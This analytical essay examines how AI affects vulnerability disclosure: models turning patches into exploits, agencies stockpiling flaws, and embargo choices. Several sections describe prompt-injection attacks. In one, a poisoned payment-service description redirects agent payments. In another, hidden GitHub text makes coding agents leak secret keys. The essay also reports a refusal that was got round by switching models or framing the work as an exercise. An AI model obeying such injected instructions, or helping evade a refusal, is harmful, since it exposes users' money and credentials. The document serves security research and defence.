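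The benefit of withholding an exploit can be roughly estimated. Suppose attackers need *D* days to rebuild it from what is already public, and users need *F* days to become safe. Withholding it then prevents at most *m* days of exposure, where *m* is the smaller of *D* and *F*. If hostile parties also find the flaw independently at a rate of *r* per day, the expected reduction in exposure is [1 − exp(−*rm*)]/*r* days.

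If *m* is 30 days, the saving is about 28 days when hostile rediscovery reaches a third in 90 days, and 25 days when it reaches a third in 30 days. The saving falls to two days at a rediscovery rate of 0.5 a day, the rate used earlier for easily found kernel bugs. For most flaws, the time needed to rebuild the exploit therefore matters more than the rediscovery rate. The formula understates the benefit because it treats one secret attacker as equally harmful to a public exploit.

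### Rebuilding an exploit from a patch

An attacker can work out a flaw by comparing the program before and after the fix. This used to be slow, specialised work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 publicly known flaws.

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each patch, the models received the changed code, the severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They had no internet access and saw neither the security advisory nor the original finder's demonstration. The team also removed the maintainers' test for each fix, because such a test can show how to trigger the flaw.

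The first task was to crash the old version without crashing the new one. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 patches, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It then had three attempts to turn each crash into an exploit that ran the attacker's code. It succeeded for eight, finishing the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model that the team ran without its safeguards, produced 11 crashes but only two exploits.

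Mozilla had published these Firefox fixes in its source code a median of 19 days before the updated browser came out. Withholding an exploit would have protected users for all 19 days if rebuilding it took a month, but for only half a day if rebuilding it took 12 hours.

Keeping source code closed gave less protection than one might expect. For 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the models had only the compiled files, an automatic reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's advisory. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of them and turned eight into complete takeovers, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. None of the other models produced a takeover.

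These results also show some value in keeping exploits private. Mythos Preview failed to build an exploit for 10 of the 18 Firefox patches and 13 of the 21 Windows patches. In those cases, a published exploit would have given attackers something that the strongest model in the test could not build from the patch. The model had only a few attempts at each patch, so more attempts might have produced more exploits. But the Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, and attacking the whole browser would have been harder.

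In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could attack the whole Firefox browser. They gave the model up to 48 hours per version and only the information that was public when each version came out. It built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A visitor only had to load a web page for the attacker to receive a file from the visitor's computer.

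According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model identified Mozilla's security fixes even though Mozilla labels them as ordinary improvements. Vague labels on public code changes therefore no longer do much to hide security fixes.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the team spent more than $100,000 on all its Firefox work, including preparation and early tests. It spent a similar amount on Chrome without success. To attack the most recent Firefox versions, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, but an attacker who kept a similar one secret could combine it with the flaws revealed by each new patch.

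Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Volunteer projects would find this difficult, for the reasons Bressers gave, but they can at least delay publishing the test that triggers the flaw.

### Rebuilding an exploit from a hint

The flaw that Madhavapeddy saw attackers probing for was a *path traversal* flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers and clients. Such flaws can let a visitor reach files outside the folder a server is supposed to share. He had received a private report of the flaw in August 2026, and its finder had used Claude Fable.

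Before studying the patch in detail, Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to look for problems in how the library handled file paths. Claude Fable refused for security reasons. DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed and found several related flaws, and the agent wrote an exploit for a local test server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy then posted the fix publicly for other developers to review, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, his own website was receiving requests that tried to exploit the same kind of flaw.

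The probes are less convincing evidence than the experiment with the agent, because automated scanners try path traversal on web servers all the time and some of these requests might have arrived anyway. The agent started from little more than the type of flaw and the right code to examine, and a bare announcement of "a path traversal flaw in cohttp" would have given an attacker both. Willison reports that Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, is seeing the same problem.

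Madhavapeddy also cites an older experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws (about 13) when it had their catalogue descriptions and 7% (about one) when it did not. In 2026, attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a Python notebook program, nine hours after its advisory came out. Nobody had published an exploit for that flaw, so the attackers probably worked from the advisory alone. For a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, the delay was 20 hours.

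*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes that cost and refusals are still obstacles. But Madhavapeddy got past a refusal by switching models, and Ament and colleagues met no refusals when they presented their work as a security exercise.

The public record shows less change than these demonstrations might suggest. *SoK* examined flaws that the US cybersecurity agency listed as exploited within 90 days of their catalogue entry, and found a median delay before listing of two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Public exploit code appeared later in 2026 than before, a median of five days after the catalogue entry, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. Attackers may not yet be using AI in this way on a large scale, or the agency may be missing the attacks.

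Another widely quoted figure, Mandiant's average time from patch to first attack, is less relevant. It fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative time means the attack came before the patch, so the attacker cannot have built it from the patch. Most of the fall also happened by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software.

### Does secrecy still protect users?

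Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that confidentiality has lost much of its value. He taught new team members that they owed finders a prompt reply and public credit in return for rare insight and for staying silent while the team prepared a fix. In his view, anyone can now run a model that is as good as almost any security researcher, so attackers can ask their own model to find flaws in a program instead of waiting for somebody to publish one.

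Valsorda thinks the difficult part is telling real flaws from false alarms, and attackers probably have the same difficulty. He had recently argued that the curl project went too far when it stopped accepting security reports for a month, but by the time he wrote the essay, he could no longer argue that answering such reports was the best way to protect users.

False alarms are also a reason for some secrecy. If an attacker's model produces hundreds of doubtful findings, a published explanation or patch identifies one that is real and saves the attacker the checking work that Valsorda considers scarce.

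Valsorda claims that anyone can run such a model, but says in a footnote that he expects open models to catch up in one to three months. *SoK* estimates that open-weight models match closed ones on security benchmarks about eight months later, and cites other estimates of four to seven months. A finder with a restricted model may therefore have a longer head start than Valsorda expects.

Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The experiments with Firefox patches suggest that this now protects them less than it used to. Withholding details is still reasonable when an exploit is hard to build, because publishing a working one would also give it to attackers who can't or won't pay for the computing needed to build their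 own.

Valsorda is therefore mostly right about shallow flaws, and the finder of one should concentrate on releasing a fix. When a flaw took an extensive search to find, or an exploit chains several steps together, secrecy can still protect users for days or weeks longer.

### Attack texts and how far they travel

An exploit for an AI agent may be a few sentences of ordinary language. Someone who could not adapt a browser exploit can paste those sentences into an email or a product listing, so publishing them helps unskilled attackers more than publishing most exploit code does.

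The same text may also work on several companies' models. Louck (2026) tested this in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* with an agent that had to arrange a payment. The description of a payment service contained instructions to send the money to an attacker. Louck tried three versions of the text on eight models from five providers, in 1,440 trials that cost 72 cents in total, and counted a success only when the agent chose the attacker's address.

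| Model | Share of trials in which the attack worked |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

The texts transferred well between some companies' models but failed on others. Google had one model at each extreme. A vendor therefore can't assume that a text published about a competitor's agent is harmless to its own. Several of the models were old by July 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the newest models would respond.

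Louck also found that the three versions of the text worked about equally well. The reported rates of 48 to 56% can't be quite right, because the results for the individual models average 47%. If the general finding holds, withholding the exact wording would not delay an attacker who knew the idea. Nobody appears to have measured how long others take to reproduce a withheld attack text, so a finder has to judge this case by case. One way is to give the general description to a colleague who has not seen the text and time how long they take to write one that works.

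An attack text can also remain useful to attackers after the vendor responds. A filter may block only the published wording, as happened with the Copilot Studio fix. As The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out, nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A text that exploits a weakness in such a model may therefore never be safe to publish.

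Defenders need exploit texts to test their own agents. The person who finds a flaw can share these texts privately with vendors and known testers, and publish the general technique with results for each model. A public example can use a harmless request, such as telling the agent to add a particular word to its answer, although an attacker could easily replace it with a harmful one.

### A staged release for shopping agents

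The payment experiment was part of a larger study of platforms on which AI agents buy services and move money. Louck reported 33 flaws in three of them: CoralOS, Fetch.ai's uAgents, and Google's payment protocol AP2. Most were code or design flaws that would be exploitable whichever model the agent used. On 6 July 2026 Louck notified the organisations behind all three, with a 90-day embargo that ran to 4 October.

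The paper came out on 27 July, ten weeks before the embargo ended. It described the types of flaw, their effects and the affected versions, but withheld the exploits and the exact locations in the code until 4 October. Louck also published a tool that sits between an agent and a platform and blocks many of the attacks, so operators had a possible mitigation before the vendors acted.

This is a sensible order, but withholding the details may not have protected much. The code is public, and the paper names the version, the component and, in a few cases, the function. Simecek and colleagues found that cheap models could often identify a known flaw when given the right file. A reader with such a model could probably have found several of Louck's flaws well before October.

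Louck was less cautious with the attack texts. Louck withheld the exploit code but says the exact texts from the payment experiment are in the project's public repository. Those texts rely on CoralOS accepting a poisoned service description, and the newer version that Louck checked still had that flaw. Anyone who worked out how to plant a description would already have had tested wording for it.

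It was also unclear whether fixes were coming. CoralOS had repaired one of its flaws in that newer version, but neither CoralOS nor Fetch.ai had responded when the paper appeared. Google's reward programme for open-source software had declined the AP2 reports. If no vendor is working on a fix, 90 days of partial secrecy mainly gives operators time to protect themselves. The early description and the defensive tool were therefore probably more useful to users than the withheld exploits.

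### Comment and Control

The security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, found a single attack pattern that worked on agents from three vendors: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three had access to secret keys and read text that strangers can post on the code-hosting site GitHub. Hidden or disguised instructions in that text could make an agent reveal the keys. Guan called the attack Comment and Control and published the details in April 2026.

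Anthropic received the report in October 2025. In November it rated the flaw critical and paid $100, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March. Google paid $1,337, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

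None of the three companies published a security advisory or obtained a CVE identifier, the catalogue number that lets security software recognise a flaw, though Anthropic did add to the security advice in its documentation. Many projects *pin* a tool, which means they keep using one chosen version until somebody changes it. Users of a pinned version had no notice telling them to update, and their vulnerability scanners had no CVE identifier to look for.

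The vendors' silence did little to stop attackers, because the attack closely resembled ones that researchers had already published, and anyone could try it by posting on a public GitHub project. The vendors could have left the attack text out of an advisory and still named the affected versions and told users to update, to remove secret keys from the agent's environment, or to keep the agent away from strangers' posts.

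The vendors may have hesitated because they had no complete fix to announce. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of its design. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added more instructions to the model's prompt and Anthropic had blocked one command, but that both agents kept most of the access that made the attack dangerous. Guan expected the attack on Anthropic's agent to work again with different wording, but had not tried a full bypass. A warning is more useful when the fix is incomplete, because users who update are still partly exposed and may want to restrict the agent themselves.

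In October 2026, *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reported that a single file could let an attacker read a developer's whole disk through VS Code or Codex, both of which were still unpatched. Attackers could read the article too, but it gave developers reason to be careful with strangers' files in those two tools.

### What AI vendors' policies leave to the finder

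Many vendors give a finder little guidance on what to report or publish. Of the 264 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, only 46 clearly encouraged or explained the reporting of AI flaws. Another 115 had policies that did not mention AI, and the remaining 103 either rejected reports of AI flaws or had no way to receive them.

The study's percentages for particular kinds of flaw come from few policies. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 cases where a policy mentioned it, and jailbreaks were in scope in 3 of 11. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason is weaker for an agent that can send messages or spend money, because a jailbreak of such an agent could affect other people.

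Policies that mention AI also tend to be more helpful in other ways. About 65% of them promise a response within a stated period, compared with 31% of the others, and 67% offer researchers some protection from legal action, compared with 18%. Vendors whose policies mention AI probably have larger security teams, so adding a paragraph about AI to a policy would not by itself produce the same results.

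A vendor that rejects a report has usually not promised a fix, so a finder who waits for one could wait indefinitely. The finder should instead warn users and describe the general technique, but keep any attack text that works on other companies' models private for longer.

Piao and colleagues also mention calls for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers, and relays that would pass a report along the supply chain. Shayne Longpre and colleagues made proposals of this kind in 2025. With a relay, one report of Comment and Control could have gone to all three vendors and then to makers of similar agents. But a relay would also give more people access to working attacks. It would be safer to circulate the description first and give the exploit only to vendors who need it to test a fix.

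### Choosing the level of detail

The table below is a judgment based on this evidence and assumes the embargo periods suggested earlier still apply. "Soon" means another party will probably find the flaw within about 30 days, and "later" means it will probably take several months or more. Real attacks still call for an immediate warning, regardless of the table's recommendation.

| Kind of flaw | State of the fix | Rediscovery | Publish | Hold back |
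|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code flaw in a hosted service | In place for everyone | Soon or later | Everything, after checking that the fix works | Anything that still works on another product |
| Code flaw in a hosted service | Not ready | Soon | Product and the feature to switch off, once the vendor has had its first week | Explanation and exploit, until the fix or the deadline |
| Code flaw in an installed tool | Released, but many users have not updated | Soon | Affected versions and explanation | Exploit for a few days, or not at all if the explanation is enough to rebuild it |
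| Code flaw in an installed tool | Released, but many users have not updated | Later | Affected versions and mitigation | Explanation and exploit for up to 30 days, if the patch does not make them obvious |
| Code flaw in an installed tool | Not ready | Soon | Product and mitigation, if users can act on them | Explanation and exploit, until the fix or the deadline |
| Code flaw in an installed tool | Not ready | Later | Nothing before the deadline | Everything, except from the vendor |
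| Design flaw | Partial or none | Soon | Product, the permissions to restrict and the general pattern | Exact steps, until makers of similar agents have had time to respond |
| Design flaw | Partial or none | Later | A private warning to deployers first, then a general description | Exact steps, for as long as they would be hard to work out |
| Model weakness | Filter in place | Soon | General technique and results for each model tested | Exact texts that still work on other models |
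| Model weakness | None, or the model is downloadable | Later | A general warning about what the agent should not be allowed to do | Technique and exact texts, except from vendors and known testers |

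## What labs and governments gain by keeping flaws secret

Most outside researchers who withhold a flaw intend to publish it eventually. A government may want to keep one for years so that its spies can use it, and an AI lab may hold thousands because it can't report them fast enough. In both cases, users are safe only as long as nobody hostile finds the same flaw.

### The expected private life of a flaw

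A flaw with a constant discovery rate *r* stays private for 1/*r* on average. The table applies this to three of the rates used earlier. The last column gives the number of new flaws a holder would have to find each year to keep 50 that nobody else knows.

| Discovery by others | Average private life | Half found within | New flaws needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 17 years | 12 years | 3 |
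| One-third in 90 days | 222 days | 154 days | 82 |
| One-third in 30 days | 74 days | 51 days | 247 |

The 17-year figure is an extrapolation, since RAND's records cover only 14 years. Ablon and Bogart put the average at 6.9 years, using a narrower set of exploits. An average can also mislead when a stock mixes easy and hard flaws. If half the flaws in a stock are rediscovered at the slowest rate in the table and half at the fastest, their average life is 8.6 years, but others find just over half of them in the first year.

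A stock of secret flaws is expensive to maintain when other people soon find the same flaws. At the fastest rate of rediscovery, the holder needs 247 new flaws a year to replace the ones others have found. Rediscovery also endangers the holder's own citizens, who may still be running the affected software.

AI also makes it easier for an agency to replace the secret flaws it loses when others find them. If a new model doubles both the rate at which the agency finds flaws and the rate at which others rediscover them, the agency's stock stays the same size, but others find twice as many of its flaws each year. An agency that tracked only the size of its stock would not notice the added danger.

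When a flaw is likely to be rediscovered soon, its holder also benefits from using it quickly. Ablon and Bogart found that BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Over 22 days, the chance that someone else finds the flaw is 0.4% at the slowest rate in the table, 9% at the middle rate and 26% at the fastest. A holder with a model that builds exploits in hours avoids most of that risk, so faster rediscovery can encourage an agency to use a flaw sooner instead of reporting it.

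The same reasoning makes an unreleased model valuable. Suppose a lab's model finds a flaw that nobody else can find for 120 days, and after that the flaw has the fastest rediscovery rate in the table. The flaw then stays private for an average of 194 days instead of 74. The lab could use the 120 days to get the flaw fixed. If the vendor needs 60 days and the lab reports the flaw at once, the fix arrives 60 days before anyone else can find it. If the lab waits until day 90, the flaw stays unfixed for 30 days after the lead ends, with a one-in-three chance that someone finds it in that time.

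Any lead that labs and governments gain by keeping flaws secret may be short. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to find new vulnerabilities in real software.

### Weighing a year of secrecy

Suppose a government gains the same amount each day it can use an unfixed flaw, and its citizens suffer the same harm each day a hostile party also knows about it. Keeping the flaw secret for a year is worthwhile only if the daily gain, as a share of the daily harm, is greater than the share of the year in which a hostile party knows.

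| Discovery by others | Hostile knowledge if every finder is hostile | Hostile knowledge if one finder in ten is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 11 days (3%) | 1 day (0.3%) |
| One-third in 90 days | 186 days (51%) | 28 days (8%) |
| One-third in 30 days | 292 days (80%) | 77 days (21%) |

A flaw in equipment that only a foreign army uses could be worth keeping secret at any of these rediscovery rates. If the flaw is in software that runs domestic hospitals, the harm might be hundreds of times the gain, so reporting it would be better even at the lowest rates.

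The calculation assumes that whoever decides cares about both the gain from secrecy and the harm. In practice, an intelligence agency gains while hospitals suffer the harm. An agency that ignores the harm has little reason to report a flaw, however likely others are to find it, because it can keep using the flaw after they do, until somebody fixes it.

### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

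The United States tries to correct this by having several agencies decide together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which favours disclosure. Michael Daniel, one of its architects, said in CyberScoop's *Zero-day study* that its designers knew "anything we could discover, someone else might also discover". The public rules are in a U.S. government charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017).

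An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the National Security Agency (NSA). The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five to respond. If the agencies cannot agree, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board includes the intelligence agencies as well as departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Energy, whose industries would suffer from an attack. The government is supposed to disclose the flaw unless it has an "overriding interest" in using it.

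The charter lists questions for the board to consider, including how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, whether users can protect themselves without a patch, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or police work. The board must also judge how likely hostile parties are to discover the flaw or otherwise learn of it. This covers both rediscovery and theft, but the charter gives no method for estimating either.

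The board has options between full disclosure and silence. It can tell users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or limit how its own government's agencies use the flaw. Agreements with private sellers and foreign partners can restrict what it may disclose.

Once a year, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret. That interval suits the slowest rate in the table, but it is far too long for flaws that public models find easily. At the slowest rate, the chance that someone else has found a flaw takes about 21 months to reach 10%. It takes 23 days at the middle rate and 8 days at the fastest. After a year at the middle rate, the chance is 81%.

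#### Flaws that only one state could find

Intelligence officials use the term NOBUS for a flaw that "nobody but us" can exploit. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, has cited a weakness in encryption that would take acres of supercomputers to use. If an adversary couldn't find or use a flaw, keeping it secret wouldn't put anyone at home at risk.

Herr and colleagues mention the common view that the NSA relies heavily on mathematics and may therefore hold an unusually large share of cryptographic flaws. They also found no public research on how government-held flaws differ from others. The claim that only one state could find a flaw depends on a judgment about adversaries' abilities, which they hide, and it stops being true once they improve enough to find the flaw. Even while the claim is true, an adversary who couldn't find the flaw could still steal it.

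### RAND and Herr on whether to keep flaws

Ablon and Bogart describe the main argument in terms of how many flaws rival governments have in common. Disclosing a shared flaw protects people at home and stops the rival from using it. If the governments share few flaws, disclosure gives up a useful tool and leaves the rival's tools untouched. RAND's low collision rate favours keeping flaws secret, and Ablon told CyberScoop that doing so "could be a more viable strategy" than people commonly believed. But RAND had no rival government's records, so it could not measure the overlap directly.

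Herr and colleagues disagreed, arguing that RAND's dataset was small, secret and very difficult to replicate. They also argued that nobody knows enough about how skill is distributed among governments, criminals and researchers to treat one group as representative of another. In their Android example, about 17 of the 287 serious flaws recorded in 2016 would have had a second finder at a rediscovery rate of 6%, compared with 63 at their own rate of 21.9%.

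The first version of Herr and Schneier's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (2017) combined its rediscovery rates with an estimate of the NSA's stock of undisclosed flaws, and suggested that rediscovery of government secrets might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. The October revision dropped that calculation because no public evidence shows what the NSA's flaws are like. It recommends only that governments review their standards for keeping flaws secret and study how rediscovery differs for software such as cryptographic libraries, where a flaw affects many people.

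After that revision, the two positions are closer than the public debate suggested. Herr's rates cover newly reported flaws in heavily searched software, while RAND's 5.7% covers an old stock of flaws from which most of the easily found ones are gone. Both findings support reporting a new, ordinary flaw promptly, and they make it easier to defend keeping an obscure flaw secret when it has survived for years.

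AI weakens the second half of that advice. A flaw that survived ten years of human searching is hard for people to find, but a stronger model may find it on its first day. GLM-5.3 found flaws in code about 40 years old. An agency should therefore reconsider every flaw it holds, including those that have stayed secret longest, whenever a much stronger model comes out.

### Does fixing one flaw matter if there are many?

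Supporters of keeping flaws secret also argue that software contains so many that reporting one makes little difference. Geer argued in 2014 that each fix noticeably reduces the number left if flaws are sparse, but is almost irrelevant if they are dense. Rescorla's and Ozment's studies of the supply of flaws reached opposite conclusions, and the counts from 2026 suggest that flaws are dense in much widely used software.

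When a system has many flaws, an adversary is less likely to know about any particular one, which favours keeping it secret. The adversary can also know about many others, so fixing one leaves it almost as capable as before, as when a rival intelligence service loses one of its 20 working exploits.

A single leaked or copied exploit can let a criminal gang that has none of its own attack thousands of organisations. Fixing one flaw can therefore prevent a great deal of crime, even if it barely affects espionage.

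#### What Project Glasswing changed

Project Glasswing gives the best recent evidence on whether fixing many flaws reduces attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a dozen launch partners, mostly large US technology companies, and in June it added about 150 organisations. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares the flaws these large firms disclosed with those disclosed by Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded.

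Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the excluded firms and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from an earlier rate of 1.4%, a drop of about two-thirds. The number of exploited flaws did not change.

Much of the fall in the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited comes from the rise in disclosures rather than a drop in attacks. If the number of disclosed flaws doubles and the number exploited stays the same, the share halves. The result suggests that attackers were not using most of the additional flaws. That fits the view that flaws are dense and that different finders' stocks overlap little, at least over a few months. The extra fixes may still have been useful, because attackers might have found those flaws later.

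The study found no sign that publishing the extra flaws also helped attackers, who often work from patches and advisories. This is some evidence against keeping flaws secret to prevent attacks, although these firms had fixes ready and many other vendors would not.

The study also found that restricted access shifted risk from the partners to other companies. An outside researcher who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Those companies had more people searching their code for flaws but lacked access to the strongest tool. Anthropic chose the partners, and Chinese firms differ from them in many other ways, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

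### Theft and the Shadow Brokers

The Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools in August 2016. In April 2017 the group released an exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched only a month before. In May, the WannaCry worm used the exploit to spread through computers without the patch. Dark Reading (2017) describes the new charter for the Equities Process as a response to demands for openness after the leak.

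Theft can also end a flaw's secrecy. If thieves have about a 5% chance each year of taking the whole stock, the average time a flaw stays private at RAND's rediscovery rate falls from 17 years to about 9. A holder of 50 flaws would lose about three a year to rediscovery and an average of about two and a half a year to theft. But a theft would take all 50 at once, and vendors would then have to fix them while attackers already had working exploits.

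One advantage of short-lived flaws is that an agency that uses or reports them quickly has fewer for anyone to steal, which limits the damage from a theft. An agency that keeps buying replacements to maintain a stock of 50 doesn't get this benefit.

### Reporting rules in China and the European Union

A government can also acquire flaws by requiring companies to report them. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that provide network products in China to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The regulations also restrict publication before a fix and forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's provider.

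If a vendor takes 60 days to produce a fix, the ministry knows about the flaw for 58 of them. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports of such flaws reach an arm of China's civilian intelligence service. This access gives the service an opportunity to use the flaws, but doesn't show how often it does.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, has a narrower rule that requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities attackers are already exploiting, starting in September 2026. They must send a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Attackers already know about these flaws, so telling a government about them adds less danger. A central collection of unfixed flaws is still worth stealing, as security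 specialists warned while legislators were drafting the law.

| Rule | Flaws the government learns about | When |
|---|---|---|
| US Equities Process | Those its agencies discover, buy or otherwise learn of | Before the review begins |
| China's 2021 regulations | Any flaw a provider learns of in its network product | Within two days |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Only those that attackers are already exploiting | Early warning within 24 hours |

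These rules affect a researcher who finds one attack that works on several companies' agents. If one of the companies is Chinese, the attack pattern could reach the ministry within two days of the researcher's report to that company, while the others are still fixing the flaw. Leaving that company out would expose its users. A reasonable compromise is to tell every vendor on the same day, but only after a temporary protection is ready, such as a setting that turns off the affected feature.

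The EU rule covers products such as a coding agent installed on a laptop. It mostly leaves out services that run entirely on the vendor's servers, so an attack on a hosted agent may not trigger the same report.

### AI labs with flaws in other people's software

Labs now hold large numbers of unfixed flaws even when they intend to report them all. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 97, which left about 1,500 apparently unpatched. By November, that number had risen to about 4,460.

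Others had not reached maintainers. By November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the reviewed flaws to maintainers. Up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws were therefore unreported, though the true number is probably lower because the confirmed total includes some duplicates and some bugs that maintainers already knew about.

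Anthropic attributes the delay to limited capacity, which is believable given how overloaded maintainers are, and there is no sign that the company uses the flaws for attacks. For users, though, the result resembles a stockpile, because a thief could copy the whole list and other people could find some of the flaws independently. Others would find about 400 of 4,100 flaws within 90 days at the rediscovery rate for browsers, or nearly 1,400 at the rate for easily found flaws in heavily searched code.

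A lab has its own reasons to delay disclosure. Publishing an unfixed flaw in a volunteer's project could anger the maintainers whose cooperation the lab needs and make the lab look responsible for any attacks. Unpublished flaws are also useful for testing new models, because a model can't have learned the answers from public reports. But publishing fixed flaws advertises a lab's model, so labs have a stronger commercial reason to disclose than intelligence agencies do.

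Labs can also miss their own deadlines for publishing flaws. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that serious flaws had gone unpublished past its old limit, but it didn't say how many there were or how late they were. It has promised to publish the overdue reports under a policy that takes effect in January 2027, so outsiders will soon be able to check whether it follows its own rule.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

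In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they were keeping a more serious kind of secret. In a joint statement, they said that each company had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption now used online, during tests of models they had not yet released. No ordinary patch can remove these weaknesses, so users have to move to newer encryption that relies on different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers.

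The labs reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They described the general problem and the remedy but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Three days earlier, US agencies had announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to change their encryption faster.

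#### The reported request to pause

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both labs to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every lab had agreed. It added that Google had made similar progress, though less of it, and that the labs had been discussing the matter privately with the government since the summer.

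The NSA then disputed the impression these reports gave (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The claim that it did therefore rests on anonymous accounts, and neither the labs nor the agency has publicly settled whether it is true.

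A pause would protect better against theft than against independent discovery. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the labs' work, and a lab that stops has fewer new results to steal. But a pause would not slow a foreign team working independently. Suppose four teams could find a given weakness and one of them is hostile. If the other three stop, the total discovery rate falls by three-quarters, but the hostile team is as likely to find the weakness as before, and defenders are less likely to find it first. Anthropic and OpenAI made much the same argument in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

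#### How long the secret might last

A large intelligence agency seemed most likely to have exclusive knowledge of flaws in cryptography. Two private companies have now found cryptographic weaknesses within months of each other, which is a reason to doubt that such knowledge will stay exclusive, though it doesn't prove that others have already found the same flaws. The labs did not disclose whether they found the same weaknesses, and nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA already had them. The labs also withheld the dates, which may be sensible for security but prevents outsiders from calculating exactly how far apart the discoveries were.

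None of the rediscovery rates was measured on mathematics of this kind. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their encryption in the first half of 2027. Between the statement and the end of June 2027, the chance that somebody else finds a given weakness is 3% at RAND's slow rate and 61% if a third of such weaknesses are found in 90 days. Because that range is so wide, the safest plan is to change the encryption quickly and treat secrecy as a way to gain time, as the agencies and labs both recommend.

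Withholding the method is easier to defend here than for most software flaws, because users can follow the warning and install the new encryption without it, and publishing it would mainly help attackers. The government's position is less clear, since it may want to use the weaknesses against foreign targets while warning its own agencies. The Equities Process appears broad enough to cover flaws that companies report to the government, but the labs did not say whether a review had taken place.

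### Flaws in a lab's own agents and in its rivals'

A lab that finds a flaw in its own agent has less reason to publish than one that finds a flaw in somebody else's software. Publication invites bad press and can help attackers if the fix is incomplete. When the agent is hosted, the lab can fix a code flaw on its servers and say nothing. Nobody else can find the flaw after that, so staying silent carries no risk from rediscovery. The lab does have a strong reason to fix the flaw quickly, since the theft of a customer's data would embarrass it far more than an advisory would.

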